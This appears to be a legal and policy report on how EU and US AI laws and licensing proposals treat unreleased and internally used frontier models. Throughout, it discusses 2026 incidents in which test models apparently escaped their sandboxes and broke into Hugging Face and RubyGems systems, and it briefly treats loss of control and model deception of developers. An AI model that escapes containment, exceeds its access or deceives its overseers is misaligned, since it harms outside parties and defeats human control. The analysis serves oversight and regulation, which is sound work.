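If a company uses its most capable model only in-house, the word "always" suggests that it has duties, but the exception for internal processes suggests that it doesn't. One way to reconcile the two is to let "always" override the exception for internal processes but not the definition. The duties would then cover a systemic-risk model that staff use for ordinary work, but not one that they are still developing. The order of the sentences gives this reading some support, since "always" comes straight after the exception for internal processes.

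### Three readings of when the Act applies

On the simplest reading, a general-purpose model is exempt until its developer releases it. The argument goes like this:

1. Article 2(1), which sets the Act's scope, covers developers that place general-purpose models on the market. For systems, it also covers putting them into service, but it does not mention this for models.
2. Placing a model on the market means supplying it for distribution or use on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity.
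3. A developer that keeps a model on its own servers has not supplied it to anyone.
4. Article 2(8) exempts testing before that point anyway.

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told the broadcaster Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity", according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

A second reading brings in internal deployment. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a memorandum for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, sets out several routes to this conclusion. The most persuasive has three steps:

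1. A developer puts a system into service when it supplies the system for its first use, and the definition includes the developer's "own use in the Union".
2. Companies rarely use a bare model for internal work. To write code or run experiments, a model needs an interface, tools and permissions, which make it part of a system.
3. Under recital 97, a model counts as being on the market once its developer has built it into such a system and put the system into service.

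The Act would then apply to a model from the day the company's staff started using it, even if customers never did. Pistillo also notes that the Commission's own guidelines include a model "used for internal processes" among their examples of models placed on the market.

Pistillo calls the question open, and there are good objections. The third step relies on a recital, while for models the binding text mentions only placing them on the market. The exception for purely internal processes supports the opposite conclusion. "Own use in the Union" may exclude a developer whose staff use the system only in California, although Pistillo argues that the Act could still apply if European colleagues used its output.

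Pistillo replies that excluding internal models would be perverse, because the Act would then cover a company's weaker in-house systems and miss the most capable ones. That is a strong argument about what the law should be, but a court might decide that only legislators can fix the problem.

On a third reading, Article 2(8) adds very little, because a developer has no duties to be exempted from until it places a model on the market or puts a system into service. Pistillo largely accepts this, and treats Article 2(8) as confirming the Act's scope instead of creating an exception to it. But lawyers usually assume that every provision in a law has an effect, so one could also infer that some duties must start earlier. The most likely source of such duties is the sentence on real-world testing, because it lets the Act regulate trials of a high-risk system before anyone can buy it.

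Michèle Finck, a law professor, published an article on the research exemptions in 2025. According to the University of Tübingen, she finds them ambiguous and hard to apply, and wants clearer official guidance.

The third reading matters when a test goes wrong. If Article 2(8) only confirms that no duties have started, the Commission cannot prove a breach just by showing that the article does not cover an escaped model. It must also find a duty that applied at the time. The Act's procedure for real-world testing is unlikely to supply one, because it was written for high-risk systems, and an agent on a hacking test is probably not one of those.

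### Three cases

The readings give different results for some kinds of work:

| | Exempt until release | Internal deployment counts | Article 2(8) adds little |
|---|---|---|---|
| A released model that its developer tests again | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| An unreleased model in a closed test | Exempt | Exempt | No duties yet |
| An unreleased model that writes the company's code | Exempt | Covered, at least for staff in the EU | Depends on whether internal use counts as market placement |

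The retest is the easiest case because Article 2(8) covers only activity before a model is placed on the market. Tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the attack on Hugging Face, fall into this category from its launch in July 2026. However, testers often use a version that customers can't buy. Under Recital 97, a modified model can count as a new one, so a company might argue that its test version was a separate, unreleased model. That argument would be weak if the company had only switched off some external filters, and stronger if it had retrained the model.

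All three readings lead to the same result for an unreleased model in a closed test. The research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was in this category, at least until it got out of the test. Without a release, it might never have come under the Act.

The choice of reading matters most for the model that writes code. Article 2(8) exempts work on a model, and staff who rely on the model every day to write code are hard to describe as developing or testing it. The exception for internal processes may not help the company much either, because code often ends up in a product, so writing it could be essential to serving customers. That exception would more likely cover a model that only summarises staff meetings.

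The company might argue under Article 2(6) that the model writes code only for scientific research. To judge such claims, Pistillo borrows from REACH, the EU's chemicals law. REACH defines scientific research as work under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year. It puts product development, such as scaling up production in a pilot plant, in a separate category. By analogy, training a small model to misbehave so that researchers can study the fault would be scientific research, while using a model to improve the training of the company's next product would be product development.

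REACH is a useful comparison because its research exemption depends on both the purpose of the research and a quantity that an inspector can check. But Pistillo doubts that scale is a reliable test, since the Large Hadron Collider is enormous and plainly scientific. Purpose is also hard to determine, because a discovery about how models work can end up in the next commercial model.

The Act could have avoided some of this uncertainty by mentioning internal deployment. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) points out that California's Senate Bill 53 does mention it. The bill requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from their own use of frontier models.

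### Duties that reach back into development

Article 55 requires developers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The risks include those that arise during development, so a company has to start this work before release. The Commission says these duties apply to a model "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement" (Soares 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). OpenAI and Anthropic have also signed a voluntary code of practice, which commits them to continue developing a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable.

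This seems to contradict the rule that duties begin when a model is placed on the market. Most plausibly, releasing a model triggers the duties, which then cover what the developer did beforehand. GLP similarly applies to a drug safety study from the start, because the company intends to submit the results later. Wernick and Meding note that AI developers also have to plan for compliance while still doing research.

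A duty that depends on release would not apply to an AI model that never reaches the market, even though such a model can still write most of a company's code or break into someone else's servers. In drug development, careless studies matter less if the company never submits the drug to the FDA, because the drug then can't lawfully reach patients in the United States.

Even for models that reach the market, the AI Office may be able to act only after the dangerous work is over. The prospect of a fine may make developers more careful, but the Act gives the office no equivalent of the FDA's 30-day review before a first human trial.

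The duty to report incidents raises the same problem. Soares writes that OpenAI's models escaped a test in May and interacted with RubyGems, a service for sharing code, and that OpenAI failed to file a report the Act required. If OpenAI did have to report this, either the reporting duty applied to models in testing, or one of the models involved was already on the market.

### The Commission's inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

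The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. By early September it had sent requests for information to more than 30 AI companies worldwide, according to MLex (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said in October that the first requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

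On 14 October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the break-ins. Both companies had provided documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. The investigations could open that month or slip to January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A Commission spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. As of 6 December, the Commission had not announced a formal investigation or found that either company had broken the law.

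Officials and unnamed sources have suggested three different grounds for applying the Act:

- **Internal use.** The Commission told MLex that internal use of a model, including the kind of testing OpenAI and Anthropic did, might count as market placement. It planned to judge each incident separately.
- **Escape.** An unnamed Commission official told Euronews, "We won't enforce in the testing phase." But the official said the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case.
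- **Failed risk assessment.** Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks properly during internal research.

The internal-use argument goes further than Pistillo's, which would exempt tests run before a model is deployed. If every internal test counted as market placement, Article 2(8) would exempt almost nothing, because developers test nearly all their models internally.

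The argument from escape is the most sensible as policy. According to Bot Mutiny, the Commission compares the incidents to a virus escaping from a laboratory, which is essentially the exposure criterion. But the argument fits the text of the Act poorly. Placing a model on the market means supplying it in the course of a commercial activity, and Hugging Face was the model's victim rather than a customer. Scannell called it "a bit of a stretch" to say that a developer puts an agent into service when it escapes. The sentence on real-world testing does not clearly help the Commission either, since OpenAI had intended to run a closed test.

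Failure to assess risks looks like the strongest ground against the companies for any model they later released, because the risk-assessment duties also cover development. This ground is weakest for OpenAI's research model. The companies might also argue that the break-ins they disclosed in July happened before the AI Office could enforce the Act. The duties had, however, applied to new models since August 2025.

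### Whether the Act needs to change

Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that judging incidents case by case "is not enough for legal certainty". He thinks the Act should be adequate for frontier models, but would need updating if the exemption turned out to cover models that escape. He also thinks the risk begins when the technology exists, which may be well before release.

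Others think the present law is enough. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, argued that the exemption cannot create a "regulatory black hole" for an experimental agent that has started operating in the real world. Brando Benifei, the Parliament's lead negotiator on the Act, told Soares that the AI Office has the powers it needs but lacks resources and political support.

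Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, sees no consensus on how the Act applies to models that are still in testing. He attributes this to the Act's origins in product law, which assumes that a company decides when to put something on the market. Under the EU's product liability rules, a manufacturer can argue that a product left its control against its will. Gori asks whether an AI developer should only have to say this, or whether regulators should examine what it did to keep the model from escaping.

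Examining the precautions seems the better approach. It would distinguish the unknown flaws in OpenAI's sandbox from the internet connection that Anthropic failed to notice. It would also give developers a reason to improve containment before an accident. But regulators could apply it to unreleased models only if the law required containment.

### What the AI Office can do

Press accounts differ on whether the AI Office can keep a model off the European market. Scannell told MLex that it cannot, and that fines are the most it can impose. Soares reported that the Office can ask developers to withdraw or recall a model or restrict its availability.

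The Act supports parts of both accounts. Article 93 lets the Commission request the steps Soares lists. The Commission cannot remove a model itself under that article, but it can fine a developer that ignores the request under Article 101. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a large developer, such a request would in practice be close to an order.

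Market restrictions do little about a model that was never on the market. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a company can also say it has shut down the model and moved to another. He suggested measures to prevent the next incident, such as limits on internet access until the company fixes its safety problems.

The AI Office could probably ask for this too. Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate a model, and if the evaluation raises serious concerns about systemic risk, Article 93 lets it request measures to reduce that risk. But to use these powers on a model like OpenAI's research model, the Commission would first have to show that the Act covers a model nobody planned to release.

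## Computing thresholds in European and American AI law

The EU's AI Act uses training compute, the number of arithmetic operations performed in training a model, to identify the general-purpose models that need the most scrutiny. The Commission presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ operations (Ansari, *Beyond Training*, 2026). California and New York set their thresholds ten times higher, at 10²⁶. All three use compute as a proxy for hazard, much as the NRC used megawatts for research reactors until it switched to the radiation dose an accident could cause.

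### How to estimate training compute

Engineers commonly use this approximation:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are roughly a model's weights. Tokens are the short pieces of text, often words or parts of words, that a model learns from. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to produce an output and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. If a model uses only a fraction of its parameters on each token, only that fraction counts in this calculation.

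The three runs below are invented. They assume chips that each do 400 trillion useful operations a second and cost $2 an hour.

| | Parameters | Training tokens | Operations | Chips, time and cost | Thresholds crossed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small experiment | 1 billion | 20 billion | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 1 chip for 3.5 days, $170 | None |
| Large run | 200 billion | 10 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 10,000 chips for 35 days, $17 million | EU |
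| Very large run | 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 100,000 chips for 35 days, $170 million | EU, California and New York |

The small experiment takes about 6 × 1 billion × 20 billion operations, or 1.2 × 10²⁰. A laboratory could repeat it more than 80,000 times before using 10²⁵ operations in total, and even then no model would cross the EU threshold, which applies to each model separately.

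### What the laws require above the threshold

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It calls anyone who trains a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations a frontier developer. Every frontier developer must publish a short report when it releases a model, tell the state about critical safety incidents, and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk of a model contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack.

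A "large" frontier developer, with revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Normally every three months, it must send the state a summary of any assessments of the risks from using its models internally.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is now very similar to California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original in December 2025 and an overhauled version on 27 March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

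| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| Revenue limit | None | $500 million, for the heavier duties | $500 million, for the heavier duties |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | Without undue delay | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Universities | Exempt for models developed solely for research | No exemption | Exempt for academic research, if accredited and in the state |

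Neither California nor New York requires a developer to get a model approved before training or releasing it. California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. New York's is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, a tenth of the amounts in the original act, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

The states also define critical safety incidents narrowly. Loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury, so the break-in at Hugging Face would probably not have qualified on that ground. A model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls also counts, but only if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

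### When the duties start

In California, the duties build up as a project advances:

1. **Planning.** A plan to train a large model creates no duties.
2. **Training.** A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts a run for which it "intends to use" enough compute. But the law defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10²⁶ operations, so a company could argue that some duties begin only when the count passes that figure.
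3. **Internal use.** A large developer's plan must cover the risks of using the model inside the company.
4. **Release.** The developer must publish its report before or at the same time as it makes the model available. Giving the model to outsiders mainly for testing does not count as release.

New York also requires registration. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a statement of its owners and contacts and paying a share of the regulator's costs. The requirement may come too late for a company's first frontier model, since the company isn't a frontier developer until training has begun.

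In the EU, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Developers plan large runs well in advance, so they may have to notify it before training ends. However, lawyers disagree about how far the Act applies to models that never reach the market.

Later training counts toward the threshold in all three places. If a company uses 9 × 10²⁵ operations for its original run and another 2 × 10²⁵ to train the model further by rewarding good outputs, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶. That exceeds the American thresholds, although neither stage does on its own.

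Legal duties can depend on who does the later training. A small team might download a model trained with 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations and use another 10²² to modify it. The modified model seems to be a frontier model under California's definition, which counts the original run. But the team almost certainly has no duties as a frontier developer, because a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, enough compute to meet the threshold. By contrast, the Commission's guidelines generally treat whoever modifies a model as a new developer if the modification uses more than a third of the original compute.

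### Compute, revenue and universities

The compute threshold is supposed to indicate how dangerous a model might be, while the revenue limit indicates whether a company can afford the paperwork.

In California, a start-up with wealthy investors and no customers could spend $170 million on the very large run in the table without counting as a large frontier developer. It would have to publish basic facts about the model on release, such as the languages it supports and its intended uses, but it would not need a plan for catastrophic risks. The penalty clause covers only large frontier developers, so the start-up would not face those fines even if it ignored its duties. New York also limits its fines for such failures to large frontier developers.

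New York's original bill would have handled this case better. The New York State Senate's *S. 6953-B* defined a large developer as one that had trained a frontier model and spent over $100 million on compute for such models. That test depended on what a company was building, so the start-up would have been covered before it earned anything.

At the prices in the table, universities rarely come near either computing threshold. New York's exemption also covers Empire AI, a consortium that provides computing for research in the state. A university outside New York that operated a frontier model in the state would not be exempt. California has no academic exemption, and a big research university can take in more than $500 million a year, so in principle it could count as a large frontier developer. A rule based on hazard would apply equally to a university and a company that trained the same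 model.

### Federal attempts to override state law

President Trump has tried to stop states from regulating AI, but so far without a statute. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists the main attempts. In December 2025 an executive order directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The White House published a proposed national framework in March 2026, and in July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a statement that federal law could displace some state rules. The Justice Department also moved to join a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Colorado's AI law, which the state rewrote before any court ruled. That law dealt with discrimination, so the case offers little evidence of whether SB 53 would survive a challenge.

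Congress could override the states more securely. The main House bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on 23 July 2026, as LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records. Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law as its targets. The bill would keep the 10²⁶ threshold but change the tiers above it:

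- A large developer would have revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of spending on AI development over the previous three years.
- A very large developer would have revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending. It would also have to hire a licensed outside organisation to assess its risk management.

The spending test is an improvement, but a company would have to meet both conditions, so a start-up with no revenue would still avoid the heavier duties. The bill defines a critical safety incident more broadly than California does. Loss of control would count even if nobody was hurt, so the definition would probably cover a case like Hugging Face if the model was above the threshold. The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend the development or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

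In November Trahan proposed letting states keep laws more protective than the federal one. Senators have been negotiating a separate draft that would override state AI laws and let the federal government block unsafe models, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law as of 2 December, according to Keith (2026) in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. Unless the House bill passes first, it will lapse when the new Congress begins in early January.

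### Why lawmakers chose compute

California's lawmakers wanted to cover the most advanced models "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". They also told the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. They said a good definition should use a simple test that outsiders can check, and should let developers know before training whether the law will cover them.

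A developer can estimate the compute for a large training run before it starts, since it has to reserve chips months ahead and the calculation takes one line of arithmetic. It can't test a model's capabilities until the model exists. Compute is harder for outsiders to check, because regulators mostly depend on the developer's own figures, but large clusters of chips are difficult to hide.

The threshold also leaves a lot of room for research. The small experiment in the table would need more than 800,000 times as much compute to reach 10²⁶. No official has to decide whether it is scientific or commercial, a distinction that has proved difficult to draw under the EU's research exemption.

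### How a dangerous model could stay below the threshold

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes the AI researcher Sara Hooker, who calls the relationship between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing". Hooker thinks fixed thresholds are likely to fail.

*The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁵ in about two years at the slowest rate, or in about seven months at the fastest. The range is too wide to use for scheduling changes to a threshold, but even the slowest rate would quickly make a fixed threshold out of date.

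Whether the threshold should rise or fall over time depends on which models the law is meant to catch. A threshold meant to catch every model above a certain level of danger has to fall as algorithms improve, as *The Closing Window* argues, while one meant to catch only the most advanced models has to rise as developers build bigger ones. California's review aims at models "at the frontier", which suggests a rise. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would tell a Commerce Department official to take better algorithms into account when setting the threshold, but would allow the official only to raise it. Raising it spares companies unnecessary work, but is the wrong direction if a model trained with less computing can do the same damage.

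**Training on another model's outputs.** Suppose a developer uses distillation to train a model with 30 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens generated by the very large model in the table. The training takes 6 × 30 billion × 2 trillion, or 3.6 × 10²³, operations. Generating each token takes about two operations per parameter of the larger model, or 4 × 10²⁴ operations for all the tokens. The total, about 4.4 × 10²⁴, is below both thresholds.

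A smaller model distilled from a larger one can inherit much of its ability without a comparable training run, though it will not necessarily be as capable or as dangerous. New York's original bill covered distilled models, but lawmakers dropped them from the final version, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Fine-tuning is a similar problem, since it typically takes less than 1% of the compute used in the original training.

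A developer can use more compute while a model is running, by letting it reason for longer or by having it attempt a problem many times and keeping the best answer. Ansari suggests that with enough of this extra compute, a capability that would otherwise need 10²⁶ training operations might need only 10²⁴. These figures are illustrative, not measured, but it is well established that more compute at this stage can reduce the training needed for a given capability.

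*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes a measure that is a weighted sum of the logarithms of training compute and running compute. If the weights were equal, a model trained with a hundredth of another's compute would get the same score if it used 100 times as much compute to answer. This measure probably tracks ability better than training compute alone. But users can change the amount of running compute with every question, so a regulator could not give a model a fixed score before release.

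An agent's risk depends on the tools and systems it can access. OpenAI's models were far less likely to compromise infrastructure when run with ChatGPT's instructions and software than in the original hacking tests, although their training compute was the same. A model in a sealed environment falls on the same side of a compute threshold as the same model with stolen passwords and a network connection.

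### Compute as a first filter

Most defenders of thresholds accept much of this. Ansari, who also wants rules for models in use, still calls training compute a useful "pre-screen", and describes other researchers who would combine it with capability tests and monitoring after release. On this view, a crude threshold is good enough as long as someone then examines the short list of models it produces.

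Using a computing threshold as a filter is a good answer to the complaint that thresholds catch harmless models, because a developer in the EU can try to show that its model poses no systemic risk despite crossing 10²⁵ floating-point operations. It is a weaker answer when a dangerous model falls below the threshold, because the filter gives nobody a reason to examine that model.

The EU partly remedies this by letting the Commission designate a model as posing systemic risk on other grounds, such as its capabilities or number of users. The NRC's commissioners have a similar power over research reactors that meet the 1 rem limit. SB 53 gives California's officials no such power and only encourages frontier developers to report incidents involving their smaller models, though the legislature acknowledged that models behind the frontier might one day need their own legislation.

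For research, a compute threshold works best as a filter when someone trains a small model from scratch, because little compute then usually means limited ability. It works much less well for experiments on a finished frontier model, because the model already has the abilities it gained from the original developer's training.

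## Proposals to license AI development and deployment separately

California, New York and the EU impose extra duties on developers that train large models, but none of them requires a developer to get permission before training or releasing one. Since 2023, researchers, politicians and the head of one large developer have proposed requiring such permission. Some proposals would let a regulator stop a training run, while others would let it act only when a finished model is about to be released.

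### Two licences, proposed in 2023

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a deployment licence from a development licence. Under a deployment licence, a developer could release a model widely only after showing that it met safety standards, much as a drug company must test a drug before selling it. A development licence would apply earlier, and might require the developer to protect its models from theft, keep a register of safety incidents and assess the risks before each new training run. Some of the paper's 24 authors worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft.

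They gave several reasons for regulating development as well. Thieves can steal a model before its release. Companies also let staff and contractors use models before the public can, and may build some models only to help create other products. The break-in at Hugging Face strengthened this argument, since a deployment licence alone would not have covered OpenAI's unreleased research model.

Their examples from other fields resemble AI research more closely than a power station does. In the United States, an experimental aircraft needs a special certificate and flies under restrictions, because a test flight can kill people even if its purpose is research. Laboratories that hold certain dangerous pathogens must register, accept inspections and screen the people who handle them. Both kinds of research are allowed under conditions that depend on the hazard.

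Anderljung and colleagues thought licensing would be excessive for the models of 2023. They wanted it only if models came to pose severe risks that other rules could not handle. They also suggested how test results might determine what happens to a model:

- A model with no severe risks would face no extra restrictions.
- If the results were uncertain, the developer would watch the model closely for perhaps 12 months.
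- If only some uses were dangerous, the developer would release it with safeguards against those uses.
- A model with severe risks that nobody could reduce would stay unreleased, and further experiments on it might need a regulator's approval.

In the last case, research on a dangerous model would face stricter rules than the public release of a safe one.

Governments have mostly adopted the paper's milder ideas, such as reporting and risk assessment. A 2023 US executive order required developers to report very large training runs, but it has since been revoked.

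### Approval in stages, proposed in 2024

Salvador (2024), in *Certified Safe*, worked out a full licensing process, based mainly on how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves new types of aircraft. An imaginary Federal AI Administration would run it:

1. **Planning.** The developer reports how much compute it intends to use. A project below 10²⁶ operations normally leaves the process here, although the agency could keep one with an unusual design.
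2. **Before training.** The developer applies for permission to train. It describes the model and the schedule, predicts what the model will be able to do at several points during training, and shows that its safety measures and data centres are adequate for those abilities.
3. **Training.** The agency monitors the run and compares test results with the predictions. Meanwhile, the two sides agree on a list of safety requirements and an experiment to check each one.
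4. **Testing.** The developer runs the experiments and the agency checks the results. If the model passes, the agency sets the conditions under which the developer can use and release it.
5. **After release.** The developer keeps up the required safety measures, and the agency can order it to withdraw the model.

The predictions are the most original part of the proposal. Developers have a reason to make them accurate, because overestimating a model's abilities means paying for unnecessary security, while underestimating them risks a pause in training. The predictions would play a similar role to the accident analysis that the NRC requires before anyone builds a reactor, but they would be based on much less experience. Salvador acknowledges that some abilities appear suddenly during training. A developer could also predict test scores correctly without knowing what an agent would do if it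 found a route to the internet.

Small experiments would face almost no regulation under the scheme, because they would leave the process at the first step. It is less clear whether the scheme would cover experiments that connect an approved model to new tools. It regulates the model and not the systems built around it, so it would cover these experiments only if the agency's conditions of use applied to them.

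A company would break the rules by using a model internally before approval. Salvador lists this among the five main difficulties because the company could do it secretly.

### Domestic licences with an international agency

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield 2024, published online in 2025) proposes introducing licensing more gradually. Developers would first notify the government of a frontier training run and later submit a risk assessment. If the risks grew, developers would need approval before starting a run, as companies do for rocket launches. Regulators would also set security standards, audit large data centres for undeclared runs and eventually decide whether a high-risk model could be released.

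An international agency would then check that each country's system worked. It would be modelled on the IAEA, which inspects civilian nuclear sites and writes safety standards. Countries without a certified system could not import the most advanced AI chips.

This gives the plan more force than a voluntary agreement, because few companies can supply the chips. According to Belfield, some steps in chip production involve only one to three companies, whereas each type of sensitive nuclear equipment has 6 to 59 manufacturers. But the plan works only while dangerous models need huge numbers of advanced chips. Belfield concedes that better algorithms, or ways to spread training across many sites, would weaken the case for it.

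### Proposals from politicians and developers since 2025

Republican Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill in September 2025 that would have the Department of Energy test advanced models, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. Under the text on congress.wiki, nobody could deploy such a model without complying with the programme, and violators would pay at least $1 million a day. The ban seems to depend on whether the developer cooperates, so a company that cooperated could apparently release a model that tested poorly.

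In June 2026, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan published a draft that would have required audits of the leading developers twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). An audit can find problems, but unlike a licence, it does not require the developer to wait for permission.

*A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published on 14 July 2026, is the best-known proposal from a developer. In it, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called for a US standards body to test the most capable models. The body would resemble the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers under government supervision, and AI companies would provide most of its funding. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had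 proved reliable, models would have to pass them before being released in the United States.

Hassabis would define frontier models by their test scores instead of their training compute, and would exempt all others, including those from start-ups and universities. This sensibly protects small-scale research, because the exemption depends on what a model can do and not on who built it. But the proposal has no approval step before training or internal use, so it would have missed OpenAI's research model. Hassabis published it two days before Hugging Face announced the break-in, which may partly explain the gap. The proposed body could coordinate a slowdown in development if the dangers became serious enough.

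The Trump administration was considering something similar. Faegre Drinker's *AI Briefing* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for a FINRA-like regulator. The law firm adds that Hassabis saw the government's recent emergency restrictions on two Anthropic models as evidence that developers needed predictable procedures. That gives even companies a good reason to support licensing, since the alternative may be improvised intervention. Stan reported that senators were also drafting a bill that would give AI companies a duty of care.

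The strictest proposal is the Sanders and Casar bill of September 2026. It would ban superintelligent AI and pause the development of other advanced AI until a new federal body had rules and a process for reviewing models. According to *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026), developers would then need permits to work on advanced AI, and the worst offenders could go to prison for 20 years.

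The bill defines superintelligence to include any system that matches human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or could easily be modified to do so. That could cover models already on sale. On the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released a model that its president said might count as artificial general intelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

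| Proposal | Before training | Before internal use | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two licences (2023) | Possibly a licence, with security and a risk assessment | Conditions of the development licence | Licence |
| Staged approval (2024) | Permission above 10²⁶ operations | Approval | Approval, with conditions |
| Domestic licences and international agency (2024) | Risk assessment, later approval | No separate step | Approval for high-risk models |
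| Hawley's bill (2025) | No approval | No approval | Cooperation with federal tests |
| Hassabis's standards body (2026) | No approval | No approval | Tests, voluntary at first |
| Superintelligence ban (2026) | Permit, after a pause | Unclear | Review of the model |

Internal use gets the least attention, although a developer's staff may use an unreleased model to build the next one. One idea is to require developers to evaluate a model before using it this way. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, finds this more practical than a ban on AI that improves itself, but asks who would set the criteria and who would decide whether a model had met them. Lorica is generally wary of new regulation, but any such rule would have to specify both.

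### Developers' own tiers

Some developers already have their own tiers, which require stronger safeguards as a model's measured abilities grow. Anthropic's 2023 policy, which Salvador quotes, required the company to define each capability level before advancing to the one below it. This left a "safety buffer" so that safeguards would be ready early. OpenAI's April 2025 framework required safeguards before release for models with "High" capability, and also during development for those with "Critical" capability.

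These policies can therefore cover more stages than Hassabis's proposal. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders quotes pledges by Meta and OpenAI to stop development if they could not make their models safe, and a 2023 pledge by Anthropic to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models". It says none of the three has taken meaningful steps to keep its word. That seems too harsh, since OpenAI and Anthropic both tightened their monitoring after the 2026 break-ins. Still, a company that judges for itself whether it has reached a limit has an incentive to conclude that it hasn't. California's SB 53 has made such policies less voluntary.

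Tiers based on measured ability also have a timing problem, because someone has to test a model before assigning it to a tier. The 2026 break-ins happened during tests of this kind. A developer would have to choose safeguards for the test by predicting the model's ability, or by assuming that the model is more dangerous than the previous one.

### Whether the US Constitution allows it

In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) examined whether American courts would uphold two strict AI policies. One is a licensing system that controls training, the publication of weights and access through a developer's servers. The other would make dangerous research findings secret. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns of catastrophic risks from AI.

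For licensing, they drew on three regulators:

- The FAA approves an aircraft's design and, separately, a company's ability to manufacture copies of it.
- The FDA offers a model for involving a regulator at each stage of development, which should mean fewer surprises after approval.
- The NRC requires a construction permit, an operating licence and features that prevent accidents. For AI, those features could include cutting systems off from the internet and preventing weights from leaking.

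The nuclear comparison is probably the most useful, because better containment might have prevented several of the 2026 break-ins. The aviation comparison works less well for manufacturing, since anyone with a model's weights can copy them perfectly at almost no cost. The drug comparison is looser than presented, because the proposed list of stages begins with discovery research, which the FDA mostly does not regulate.

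#### When the findings are the danger

Mark and Scher argue that research can be dangerous even if nobody turns it into a product. They compare AI chips to fissile material and better algorithms to nuclear science. Suppose a researcher uses a small model to discover a much cheaper way to train powerful ones. The experiment could not hurt anyone, but publishing the method might help people whom no regulator can reach.

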